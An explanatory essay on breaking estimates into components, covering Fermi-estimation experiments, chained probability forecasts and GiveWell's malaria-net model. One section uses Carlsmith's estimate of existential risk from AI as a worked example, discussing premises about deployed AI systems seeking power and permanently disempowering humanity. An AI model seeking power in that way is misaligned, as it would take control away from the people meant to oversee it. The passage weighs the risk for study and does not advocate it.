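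MacGregor and Armstrong misleadingly describe the improvement on the extreme problems as approximately 20-fold. For each problem, they subtracted the decomposed estimate's error ratio from the direct estimate's, then took the median of the six differences, 19.78. But these differences don't measure how much more accurate an estimate has become. The difference is 20 both when the error ratio falls from 21 to 1, which makes the estimate perfect, and when it falls from 120 to 100, which barely improves it.

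Dividing the ratios gives a more meaningful figure. The two middle gains among the six extreme problems are 1.74 and 6.61, so

median gain = (1.74 + 6.61) ÷ 2 = 4.2.

Decomposition therefore typically cut the error ratio to about a quarter of its value for direct estimates, which is a large improvement but far less than 20-fold. The reported loss on ordinary problems needs the same correction. MacGregor and Armstrong give it as 458%, from a median difference of 4.58, but the error grew by a median factor of only about 1.5.

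### Why very large numbers are hard to guess

MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to guess very large numbers too low, and very small ones, such as one in ten million, too high.

Even researchers can miss an error in a very large number. The 1975 article originally gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. Armstrong and his coauthors missed the mistake in proofreading, and later papers repeated the wrong number. AI models may make similar mistakes. In their prompt, Fortuna and Bertalanič call a dropped or extra factor of ten "the most common failure".

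Decomposition can let people avoid picturing very large numbers if they already know the large components and can picture the small ones. For example, they can judge how often a driver has an accident without imagining 24 million accidents.

The range of people's answers shows whether they guessed too high or too low. The table lists the range containing the middle half of the estimates for each extreme problem, converted from the logarithms that MacGregor and Armstrong report.

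| Problem | Correct answer | Middle half, direct | Middle half, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the US | 3.5 million | 10,000 to 2.0 million | 2.5 to 5.8 million |
| *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 1.5 to 35 million | 0.9 to 63 million |
| Athletic shoes | 23.4 million | 1 to 100 million | 56 to 690 million |
| Car accidents | 24.1 million | 100,000 to 1.5 million | 1.2 to 63 million |
| Men's pants | 124 million | 1 to 100 million | 117 million to 3.4 billion |
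| Wheat | 4.2 billion | 15 million to 30 billion | 4.5 to 35 billion |

The direct estimates fit the explanation well. At least three-quarters of people guessed too low on the problems about car accidents, men's pants and the area of the United States. On the other three problems, the range included the correct answer, but its midpoint on the log scale was too low.

Decomposition did not simply remove this bias. At least three-quarters of the decomposed estimates for athletic shoes and wheat were too high, as were most of those for men's pants. Athletic shoes show how this can happen. Factories made 23.4 million pairs, less than one pair for every ten of the country's roughly 260 million people. Someone who assumed one pair per person, which is easy to picture, would estimate 260 million, about eleven times the actual number.

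Decomposition probably did worse on the Argentine immigrants question for a similar reason. It included the US population, so the other components together had to reduce 260 million to 2,800, a fraction of about 1 in 93,000. People who answered directly only had to guess a number in the thousands, and the middle half of their answers ran from about 2,000 to 20,000. With decomposition, the middle half ran from about 4,000 to 550,000.

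People also misjudged the US population, by a median factor of 1.97 for this problem and 1.42 for bank failures. Supplying the correct population would have helped, but probably not enough. Even if it had divided the overall error ratios by those factors, they would have fallen only to about 24 and 14, still worse than the direct estimates.

The ranges also cast doubt on the car accident result. A quarter of the decomposed estimates were 1.2 million or less, too low by a factor of at least 20, and another quarter were 63 million or more, too high by a factor of at least 2.6. The geometric mean of the individual error ratios must therefore be at least 2.7, so it cannot be 1.86. Either one of the published figures is wrong, or 1.86 is the error of the group's average estimate, in which high and low guesses cancel. The median gain would still be about 4 as long as the true error ratio was below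 14.

### Predicting which problems will benefit

An estimator does not know the correct answer, so a rule for choosing between the two methods has to use other information, such as how much people say they know, which is easy to ask. MacGregor and Armstrong had people rate their knowledge of six of the problems and their expected accuracy, and then state the chance that their estimate was within 10% of the truth. The three measures gave almost the same result, with correlations above 0.99.

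However, these ratings alone are not enough to identify which problems benefit from decomposition. People who estimated directly gave their lowest knowledge rating to Argentine immigrants, the problem on which decomposition reduced accuracy the most. They rated wheat almost as low, yet decomposition cut the error on that problem to less than a sixth. For uncertain quantities, MacGregor and Armstrong therefore also recommend getting direct estimates from about 20 people and considering decomposition only if the highest quarter of the answers average seven digits or more.

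The last step in their procedure is to choose the method with the narrower range of estimates. In their own data, this rule would have picked the more accurate method for nine of the ten problems. Choosing by size alone would have been right for eight, with direct estimation wrongly chosen for the coin and decomposition for *TV Guide*. The range rule failed only for car accidents, where the direct estimates were closer together than the decomposed ones but clustered around a number that was far too low.

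The difficulty of the components also seems to matter more than the size of the answer. For six problems, MacGregor and Armstrong compared the spread of the component estimates with the spread of estimates of the whole. The components were easier to estimate than the whole for the circumference of a coin, the presidents and wheat. Decomposition improved the estimates for the coin and wheat, and made the estimates for the presidents slightly worse. The components were not easier for the circulation of *TV Guide*, bank failures and Argentine immigrants, and decomposition reduced accuracy on all three. This explains why decomposition helped with a small number like the coin's circumference and failed with the magazine's circulation.

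Decomposition mainly prevented very large errors and did not produce more estimates close to the truth. Across all ten problems, 10.9% of direct estimates were within 10% of the correct answer, compared with 9.0% of decomposed ones. People were overconfident with both methods, expecting 38.9% of their direct estimates and 32.6% of their decomposed ones to be that close. The gap between expected and actual accuracy shrank from 28.0 to 23.6 percentage points because people who used decomposition were less confident. Decomposition could therefore help someone who needs the right order of magnitude, even if it would not help produce a precise figure.

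### Weaknesses of these experiments

The conclusion about extreme numbers is based on very few problems, and the definition of "extreme" affects the result. MacGregor and Armstrong originally defined extreme numbers as those with more than seven digits, then changed this to seven or more after the reanalysis. The area of the United States has exactly seven digits, so it would not count as extreme under the original definition, and the median gain on the five remaining problems would be 1.7 instead of 4.2.

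The number of digits also depends on the unit. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that the distance from New York to San Francisco is a much larger number in inches than in miles. Changing the unit does not change what people know about the distance, though it may change how well they can express it.

None of the experiments varied the size of a quantity independently of how uncertain people were about it. Doing so would require both familiar and uncertain quantities of each size. The families problem from 1975 used a large, familiar quantity, and decomposition made little difference. The numbers of Argentine immigrants and bank failures were small and uncertain, and decomposition made estimates of both worse, but both decompositions contained a very large component. A fairer test would use a small, uncertain quantity whose components are also small.

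The two groups in the 1994 study may also have spent different amounts of time on each problem. Because time was limited, people using decomposition received only half of the problems, while people estimating directly received all of them. If the direct estimators had spent as long on each problem as the other group, some might have recalled more or split the question on their own.

In all three studies, the researchers chose the components, so the results show how well people estimate when someone else has already split the question sensibly. Splitting the question sensibly may be the hardest part. Armstrong and colleagues compared 11 students who decomposed two problems themselves with 11 who received ready-made decompositions. The students who made their own did worse on both problems, but with so few people the difference was not significant.

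In a later study, *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) trained people to build their own step-by-step calculations to check an estimate that someone had given them. People could learn to produce complete and useful calculations, but false beliefs about the facts used in them, such as a mistaken belief about a population, could seriously bias the result even when the components were well chosen.

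### Estimating a range of possible values

A single number does not show how uncertain the estimator is, so decision analysts often ask for a probability distribution instead, such as a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Someone is well calibrated if their 90% ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time. Two 1993 studies tested whether decomposition improves such distributions, and their results seem to conflict.

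In *Divide and Conquer*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) tested whether decomposition improved accuracy and calibration. Researchers generally cite the study for finding that it improved neither, even though the conditions seemed favorable. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, the researchers gave participants the US population, so no one could get that component wrong, and participants reported that the components were easier to estimate than the whole.

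*The use of decomposition in probability assessments of continuous variables* (Hora, Dodd and Hora, 1993) found that decomposition improved calibration. MacGregor and Armstrong add that it made the estimates more accurate for three quantities with at least eight digits, such as the 1986 sales of Long's Drug Stores in Hawaii.

The results may differ because people can be more or less overconfident about the components. Suppose that someone's direct estimates are typically wrong by 1 order of magnitude (OOM), but the person states a spread of only 0.4 OOM. The person then splits the quantity into four components and again states a spread of 0.4 OOM for each, although the errors are really 0.5 OOM. If the errors are independent, the combined spreads are

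stated: √4 × 0.4 = 0.8 OOM; actual: √4 × 0.5 = 1.0 OOM.

The final estimate is no more accurate than the direct one, but the stated spread is much closer to the real one. Combining the uncertainty about four components gives a wider range, even when people are somewhat overconfident about each. But if the person had stated a spread of only 0.2 OOM for each component, the combined spread would have been 0.4 OOM, the same as for the direct estimate. Decomposition would then have improved neither accuracy nor calibration.

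The choice of quantities may also explain part of the difference. Components that are somewhat too high can still improve on direct guesses that are far too low, but they can overshoot and bring no improvement when the direct guesses are only slightly too low. The results for wheat and athletic shoes in the 1994 experiment fit this pattern. People overestimated both when they used decomposition, but their direct estimates for wheat had been much worse, so their wheat estimates improved by a factor of 6.6 and their shoe estimates by only 1.3. Giving the same people both sets of questions would test this explanation.

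### Later experiments

Researchers did surprisingly little to follow up these results. The 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, excerpted in *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, found only a few studies that compared decomposed forecasts with those of a control group. In one, Edmundson (1990) asked people to forecast a series from its past figures. Their forecasts were more accurate when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random component separately. Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson (2005) found a similar benefit from estimating the effect of each special event separately when several had disturbed a series at the same time. These tasks are quite different from guessing an unknown total, because people could see the past figures.

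*Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later guide to the method, suggests splitting the same quantity in several ways and combining the results. People seem to combine estimates readily. In a 1991 study by MacGregor and Lichtenstein, people who had produced two estimates by different methods tended to settle on a number between them. This helps if one estimate is too high and the other too low, but if both are wrong in the same direction, the number in between is less accurate than the better estimate.

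A more recent paper, *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski, 2024), tested a looser form of decomposition. The researchers asked 285 people to estimate facts about animals, such as the lifespan of a red fox, and later to estimate them again. They asked some people to think of two similar animals they knew well and use those to revise their estimate. Others imagined that their first answer was wrong and looked for reasons, and a control group just answered again. The researchers then averaged each person's two answers.

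In one experiment, comparing similar animals improved accuracy more than looking for reasons the first answer might be wrong. But the three methods did not differ significantly in how often the average was closer to the truth than the first answer. The experiment provides little evidence about multiplicative decomposition, since a wolf's lifespan is not a component of a fox's.

The strongest recent evidence comes from a study of groups, *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 500 people first answered eight general-knowledge questions individually, then discussed four of them in online groups of four and tried to agree on an answer to each. The agreed answers were more accurate than the average of the members' first guesses, with a normalized error of 0.72 compared with 1.18.

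To find out why, ten raters read the conversations and scored how much each group had shared and combined its initial guesses, and how much it had broken the problem into parts. To estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, a group might average its members' guesses, or it might compare the tower to a building with 100 floors of 3.5 meters each and arrive at 350 meters. Groups that relied more on decomposition had smaller errors, but the correlation was only −0.20, so decomposition accounted for about 4% of the variation in error.

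This part of the study could not show that decomposition caused the improvement, although the researchers ruled out two other explanations. Members of groups that mainly used decomposition had not been more accurate beforehand. Those groups also talked for longer, but conversation length did not significantly predict accuracy.

A second study, with 240 people, tested the cause directly by telling some groups to decompose the problem and others to combine their initial guesses. The groups told to decompose were more accurate. In a third study, with 160 people, decomposition helped groups more than individuals. A group can bring together knowledge that no single member has, and one member can correct another's population figure before it affects the answer.

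These results suggest that decomposition can also help with numbers that are not extreme. The researchers' examples, the height of the Eiffel Tower and the number of steps inside the Obelisk in Buenos Aires, have three-digit answers. The groups chose their own components, whereas the volunteers in the 1994 Oregon experiment had to estimate Argentine immigration from components they were given. The groups could therefore look for a comparison that someone knew well and drop one that did not help.

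## Breaking the probability of an event into steps: arguments and human evidence

For an event that requires several steps, such as the bridge opening on time, forecasters can multiply the conditional probabilities of the steps. In a long chain of this kind, small changes in the probabilities make a large difference to the answer. For six steps with the same probability,

80% each: 0.8⁶ = 0.26; 90% each: 0.9⁶ = 0.53; 95% each: 0.95⁶ = 0.74.

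Few people can tell whether a step in an unfamiliar process has an 80% or a 90% chance of happening, yet using 90% instead of 80% for every step can double the estimated probability of the whole event.

Because no probability can exceed 100%, a chain of steps can underestimate an event's probability only by a limited factor. If a forecaster gives a step 80%, that estimate can be too low by a factor of at most 1.25, so a chain of six such steps can be too low by a factor of at most 3.8. For six steps at 50%, the limit is a factor of 64. A chain can overestimate the probability by any factor, because the true probability is zero if even one step is impossible.

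### A six-step estimate of risk from AI

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used a chain of premises to estimate the chance that humanity permanently loses power to AI systems by 2070. The estimate covers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that make plans and understand what they could do with power over humans. Each probability in the table is the chance that a premise is true if all the earlier ones are.

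| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
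| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, drastically reducing the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. An increase of that size requires only modest changes to the premises, since adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises gives 12%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

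Even an unstable chain can show where people disagree, which their overall estimates alone would not reveal. Good Judgment, a company that employs forecasters with strong records ("superforecasters"), had a group of them judge the same premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives their figures from May 2023. They put the whole chain at 1%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. Their figures for the first three premises were higher than his, at 80%, 90% and 58%, but their figures for the other three were much lower than his, at 25%, 5% and 40%. The largest gap, a factor of eight, was over whether costly failures would grow into a permanent loss of human power.

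### The multiple-stage objection

Several writers argue that such chains reliably produce estimates that are too low, and niplav (2024) lists the essayist Gwern among them. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known version of the argument. It starts from an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump needed to survive and gave him about a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%.

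Trump won the nomination, but events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so the outcome alone does not prove Silver wrong. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* grants that a low early forecast may have been reasonable. Stronger evidence against Silver's estimate is that, after Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

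Yudkowsky gives three reasons why multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps produces estimates that are too low. Forecasters do not update enough when they imagine the earlier steps have happened. They avoid probabilities near 100%, so every extra step lowers the product. They also leave out other ways the event could happen. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated skeptic will be tempted to list more steps.

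Jeff Kaufman defended the method after Yudkowsky called his estimate for cryonics an egregious example. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) agrees that people can mislead themselves this way but thinks that chains are useful in general. He points out that businesses routinely estimate how many customers will complete a purchase by multiplying the shares who get through each stage. He says this works much better than guessing the overall rate, but he gives no figures. A business can also measure each stage on past customers, so its components are close to known values. No one has such values for the premises about AI.

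A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used chains of steps all the time. This is some evidence that chains do not ruin forecasts, but the same people might have done as well without them.

### Steps that share a cause

An invented model of the Trump example shows how much dependence between steps can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a candidate is strong and passes each stage with probability 0.9, and an 80% chance that the candidate is weak and passes each with probability 0.4. Anyone judging a single stage in isolation should say 50%, since 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. But the chance of passing all six is

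0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ = 0.11,

seven times the 1.6% that comes from multiplying six 50% judgments. Every stage that the candidate passes is evidence of strength, so the correct conditional probabilities climb from 50% for the first stage to 58%, 68%, 77%, 83% and 87%. After four stages, the chance of passing the last two is 72%, close to what the markets said about Trump.

The multiplication rule gives 11% if the forecaster supplies those rising probabilities, but supplying them is difficult. Kaufman's chain was explicitly conditional. For example, he had thought it unlikely that simulating a revived person would be too expensive, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. But he concedes that it is very hard to imagine several surprising steps as vividly as if they had happened, and counts this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously. One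 commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that Kaufman's chain had about 30 probabilities. If the early steps all went well, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become big and successful, which would change most of the later probabilities.

Carlsmith suggests a remedy in his replies within *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a critique by Nate Soares, another AI researcher. If one underlying factor drives several steps, the forecaster should make that factor a premise. In the candidate example, the forecaster would first estimate how likely the candidate is to be strong, then judge the stages separately for a strong and a weak candidate, as in the calculation above. Carlsmith adds that the forecaster must also count the cases where a weak candidate wins. This method combines a chain of steps with the splitting by background events that decision analysts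 use, and it replaces five difficult updates with one question about the candidate.

Dependence between steps can also make a chain's estimate too high. If the council approves the bridge only after cutting its budget, the builders are less likely to finish on time. A forecaster who ignored the cuts when judging the builders' chances would overestimate the chance of an opening. The objection that chains give estimates that are too low holds for steps that succeed or fail together, as steps often do when they all depend on one person's skill or one technology's progress.

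### Reluctance to say 95%

Soares applied the second part of the objection to Carlsmith's report. If people try to look reasonably uncertain about every step, their estimates will drift toward 50%, and multiplying n steps will give about 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method.

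Carlsmith's appendix contains a partial test, a version with only three premises. He gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, so the product is

0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 4.6%,

almost the same as with six. If the number of steps had determined the answer, the shorter chain would have come out about eight times higher. However, Carlsmith was trying to keep his numbers consistent, and admits that he had grown used to thinking in six premises, so this was not an independent second estimate.

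Soares also tried both versions. His quick estimates for three premises were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For six they were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. Using six premises lowered his answer by eight percentage points, even though he was on guard against this effect. But the effect is small compared with the disagreement between the two men, whose answers differ by a factor of at least 13 in both versions. Most of that disagreement is about AI and would remain however many steps they used.

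A drift toward the middle also raises low probabilities. If three steps each have a true chance of 10% and a forecaster says 20% for each, the product is 0.8% instead of 0.1%, eight times too high. This drift therefore makes the product too low only if most of the steps are likely. Trump's last two stages were likely. Yudkowsky calculates that the market price implied roughly 90% for one and 80% for the other, and remarks on how overconfident those numbers would have sounded without a market price as evidence.

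### Routes that the chain leaves out

Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises are false. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive.

A forecaster can estimate the size of this error by asking the question backwards: if the event did happen, how likely is it that all the listed steps happened too? When the steps together guarantee the event,

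P(event) = P(all steps) ÷ P(all steps given the event).

If the bridge would go through the council, the builders and the inspection in nine out of ten cases where it opens on time, the forecast rises from 0.36 to 0.36 ÷ 0.9 = 0.40. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his 5% for catastrophes that do not fit his premises, which implies that roughly 70% to 85% of all catastrophes would fit. For cryonics, Kaufman saw only one serious route to revival, scanning the brain and simulating it, and put physical revival below 0.1%. If each author is right about the alternatives, both corrections are small, and far smaller than the sevenfold error in the candidate example.

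Soares thinks the more serious problem is choosing which outcome to break into a chain of steps. He sketched a chain for survival, in which humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%, making catastrophe the likely outcome. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three, so this chain also leaves out routes to survival.

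The probabilities of catastrophe and survival must add up to 100%, but 5% and 22.5% add up to only 27.5%, so at least one of the chains must give far too low a probability. A forecaster who builds one chain for an event and another for its opposite can see how far the total falls short of 100%, but not which chain is wrong. Carlsmith thinks that some claims do require many things to happen, such as being struck by lightning during a shark attack just after winning the lottery, and that deciding how many steps an argument needs takes judgment.

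### Listing the ways an event could happen

Listing possibilities can also push probabilities up. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge the probability of a description of an event and not of the event itself. They compare how much support they can think of for the hypothesis in question, A, with the support for the alternative, B:

judged probability of A = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

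Breaking a hypothesis into specific cases, which psychologists call unpacking, brings to mind support that people would otherwise overlook. Suppose a football fan has support of 1 for "our team wins the league" and 3 for "another team wins", and so estimates a 25% chance that their team wins. If someone names the rivals one by one, support for the alternative might grow to 4, lowering the estimate to 20%. If someone instead asks about the fan's team winning outright or on goal difference, support for that team might grow to 1.5, raising the estimate to 33%. Tversky and Koehler report that experiments confirm both effects.

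Support theory therefore predicts opposite errors for lists of steps and lists of routes. Each step in a chain is also a point at which the event can fail, so writing down six of them unpacks the alternative and should lower the judged probability. For example, Kaufman's first cryonics model had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. A list of separate routes to the event unpacks the event itself and should raise the judged probability. Six independent routes at 10% each give a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) that at least one succeeds. Someone inclined to believe in the event can raise this figure by adding routes, just as Yudkowsky's skeptic can lower the probability of a chain by adding stages.

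niplav describes a safer way to list routes, which is to define scenarios that cannot occur together and add up their probabilities. Rottenstreich and Tversky found in 1997 that people tend to give such separate scenarios too much in total, more than they give to the same scenarios judged together. But sums at least come with a warning sign. If the scenarios for and against an event add up to 130%, something is wrong, and the forecaster can scale them down. A product of probabilities always lies between 0 and 1 and so never looks impossible.

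### Judging a chain by intuition

Experiments with chance devices suggest that people who look at the steps and judge the whole by intuition give estimates that are too high, the opposite of the error that chains may produce. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) showed people sets of three spinners like those in children's games, each with a black sector, and asked for the chance that all three arrows would stop in the black. The correct answer was 12.5%, 1.6% or 0.2%, depending on the set. Three half-black spinners, for example, give 0.5³ = 12.5%.

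The chance of all three events happening can never exceed the chance of the least likely one, but fewer than half of the participants followed this rule consistently. As a group, they greatly overestimated the probabilities, and even those who followed the rule tended to put the smallest ones too high. Fischhoff varied the task, for example by adding an imaginary $100 prize or by having the spinners represent a leak of hazardous waste, exposure to it and illness. Many people misunderstood the rule in every version. In an earlier experiment that Fischhoff describes, Slovic (1969) offered people gambles with equal chances of winning, and they were much keener to play when winning required four likely events than when it required one unlikely event.

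Fischhoff suggests several causes: a coherent story is persuasive, people fix on the high probability of the first events, and they do not notice how quickly likely steps multiply into an unlikely whole. This seems to conflict with support theory, under which listing the steps should make the event look less likely. Which effect is stronger may depend on how the steps are presented. For example, describing six stages of a campaign as hurdles the candidate must clear draws attention to failure, while telling them as a story draws attention to success.

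The spinners were independent and the participants could see each one's probability, so multiplying was certain to beat intuition. Forecasters have neither advantage, but the result still matters once they have a probability for every step and must combine them. At that point they should revise any probabilities they do not trust and multiply, instead of replacing the product with an impression.

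### Evidence from forecasts and factual questions

Experiments on real questions are scarce, and the most favorable one tested a different rule. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, a 1996 study by Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, the business students whose answers became more accurate were averaging over a related event, not multiplying steps. Someone might be 98% sure that one city is larger than another. Asked to consider whether the first is a capital, the same person might say that this is 70% likely, and that the first city is larger with probability 0.95 if it is and 0.6 if it is not:

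0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.85.

The researchers concluded that the method worked because it reduced random error and made people's answers less extreme. Both benefits come from averaging. An average lies between the two conditional probabilities, whereas a chain multiplies its steps, so its result cannot be higher than the probability of its least likely step. If someone is already too confident that an event will not happen, a chain can therefore make their estimate worse where an average would help. The students' direct answers were too close to 0 or 1, which is also evidence against the idea that people always avoid extreme probabilities.

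The 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, quoted in *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, suggests why there are so few controlled tests. The reviewers thought many proposals for decomposing forecasts rested on "an act of faith", or on the fact that a decomposed forecast leaves a record that its author can defend. Such a record helps a forecaster explain a number to a manager, but it does not make the number more accurate.

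The positive results in the review, including the two by Edmundson and colleagues, come from time series, such as a shop's monthly sales. Armstrong and Collopy (1993) also made more accurate forecasts by choosing and weighting statistical methods according to what the forecaster knew about the causes of a trend. In each case the forecaster can look for the component in past data. Sales records show a December peak every year, but there is no record of earlier losses of control to AI from which to estimate Carlsmith's fifth premise. Goodwin and Wright's warning about unfamiliar components therefore applies more strongly to chains about unprecedented events.

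Commenting on a version of the post titled *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, one reader objected that sports forecasting strongly supports the method. The natural way to estimate a team's chance of winning the World Cup is to combine its chances in each match. If a team has a 70% chance of winning each of four knockout matches, its chance of winning them all is 0.7⁴ = 24%. Sport is a favorable case because there are long records of results and a team can win the trophy only by playing the matches. Another reader suspected that much of any improvement from decomposition comes from the extra thinking.

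Good Judgment's survey on Carlsmith's premises comes closer to testing a chain on an uncertain future event, but it cannot yet show whether the chain is accurate because the outcome won't be known for decades. Multiplying the superforecasters' median probabilities for the six premises gives 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave to the whole chain. The gap may reflect the multiple-stage effect, but multiplying medians can produce such a gap without it. Suppose three forecasters judge two steps at 10% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 90% and 10%. Their products are 1%, 9% and 9%, with a median of 9%, but the median for each step is 10%, and those medians multiply to 1%. The informative comparison is between each forecaster's product and that same forecaster's direct estimate. Good Judgment asked the forecasters for this comparison, but Carlsmith's summary does not give their answers.

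niplav proposed an experiment that would remove the difference in effort. Four forecasters would make 70 forecasts in under six hours, spending 20 minutes on each, with chance deciding whether they used a chain or not. It would be cheap, but probably too small. If Brier scores vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.2 and each method gets 35 questions, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

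0.2 × √(2 ÷ 35) = 0.05.

Only a difference of at least about 0.1 would then be distinguishable from chance. That is large, since answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Detecting a difference of 0.03 with the same confidence would take about ten times as many questions, or about 60 hours of work for each of the four forecasters. niplav ran the comparison on an AI model instead.

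## Cost-effectiveness models: how errors grow when many factors are multiplied

Charities and health services use cost-effectiveness models to estimate how much good a sum of money will do. Many of these models multiply many factors together, including costs, death rates and years of protection. Unlike a product of probabilities, the result has no upper limit of 100%, so it can be far too high as well as far too low. Organizations also tend to build many models and fund the programs with the best results, which introduces a further error.

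### GiveWell's model of malaria nets

GiveWell, a US nonprofit that recommends grants to health and poverty programs, publishes its models. In December 2024 it recommended $96 million for insecticide-treated bed nets in four African countries. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, named after the charity that received the grant, sets out the calculation for Nigeria, starting from an arbitrary $1 million. Reaching one child under five costs $20.20, and 22% of those children would have slept under a net anyway:

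$1,000,000 ÷ $20.20 = 49,500 children; 49,500 × 0.78 = 38,600 additional children.

The nets protect these children for 1.2 years. Malaria would otherwise kill 0.68% of them a year, and nets prevent 55% of those deaths:

38,600 × 1.2 × 0.0068 × 0.55 = 173 deaths averted.

That is a little under $6,000 per death. The rest of the model turns deaths into a score. GiveWell counts averting a young child's death as 116 times as valuable as doubling one person's consumption for a year, and compares the total with the good that the same money would do as cash for poor households. Young children's deaths alone make nets about 6 times as cost-effective as cash, or 6x. But they account for only half of the benefits in the model, because nets also save older people (20%) and may raise protected children's later incomes (30%). GiveWell then adds 53% for other benefits and drawbacks, and subtracts 4% for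 concerns about the grantee and 15% for the chance that its money displaces other funders':

6 ÷ 0.5 × 1.53 × 0.96 × 0.85 = 15x.

The figure of 116 is a value judgment, like the weights in the car-buying example, so no evidence could show that it is wrong. A donor who halved the weight on deaths at every age would get about 10x from the same facts.

For each uncertain input, GiveWell gives a range with a 50% chance of containing the true value. It also gives the score at each end of that range, with the other inputs unchanged.

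| Input | Best guess | 50% range | Score across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per child reached | $20.20 | $15.15 to $25.25 | 20x to 12x |
| Children who would have had nets anyway | 22% | 14% to 30% | 16x to 14x |
| Years of protection | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 10x to 19x |
| Yearly death rate from malaria | 0.68% | 0.34% to 1.02% | 7x to 22x |
| Reduction in those deaths | 55% | 44% to 66% | 12x to 18x |
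| Other benefits and drawbacks | +53% | +40% to +66% | 14x to 16x |
| Concerns about the grantee | −4% | −8% to 0% | 14x to 15x |
| Displacing other funders | −15% | −26% to −3% | 13x to 17x |

These ranges are also judgments. In GiveWell's earlier report on nets, *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), they reflect how uncertain staff members felt about each input.

### Five factors, each uncertain by a factor of two

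A simpler model shows how such uncertainties add up. It multiplies five independent factors. The uncertainty about each is lognormal, meaning that the factor's logarithm follows a bell curve, with a spread of 0.3 OOM, or a factor of two. By the formula for log errors in the theory section, the spread of the product is √5 × 0.3 = 0.67 OOM. A 90% range reaches 1.645 spreads to either side:

1.645 × 0.67 = 1.10 OOM, or a factor of about 13.

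If the median estimate is 10 deaths averted, the range is 0.8 to about 130. Setting each of the five factors to the bottom of its 90% range would give an answer about 1/290 of the median. This exaggerates the uncertainty, because five independent factors will almost never all be that low at once.

The mean of the product differs from its median. If a factor is equally likely to be half or double some middle value, its average is 1.25 times that value, since doubling adds more than halving takes away. For a lognormal factor the mean is the median times e^(σ²/2), where σ is the spread in natural logarithms. A factor of two gives σ = 0.69 and a ratio of 1.27, so for five factors

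mean ÷ median = 1.27⁵ = 3.3.

Multiplying five medians gives the correct median of the product but understates its mean by a factor of 3.3. Multiplying five means gives the correct mean as long as the factors are independent, whatever the shape of their distributions. Multiplying the five most likely values, which for skewed quantities are lower than the medians, gives about one thirty-seventh of the mean. Analysts often ask experts for a "best guess" without saying whether they want the median, the mean or the most likely value.

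A funder who makes many grants and wants to save as many lives as possible in total should use the mean, because it fully counts the occasional very large success. But the funder should expect most grants to fall short of the mean. In the five-factor model, the true value has a 78% chance of being below it.

Division causes a smaller discrepancy of the same kind. GiveWell's score is 20x at the low end of the cost range and 12x at the high end. These two scores average 16x, but the score at the average cost is 15x.

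If GiveWell's ranges for Nigeria are treated as independent and lognormal, the log-error formula gives a combined spread of 0.48 orders of magnitude. The middle half of the possible scores then runs from about half the median to about twice the median. The malaria death rate contributes 58% of the variance and the years of protection another 18%, so better data on the other six inputs would do little to narrow the result.

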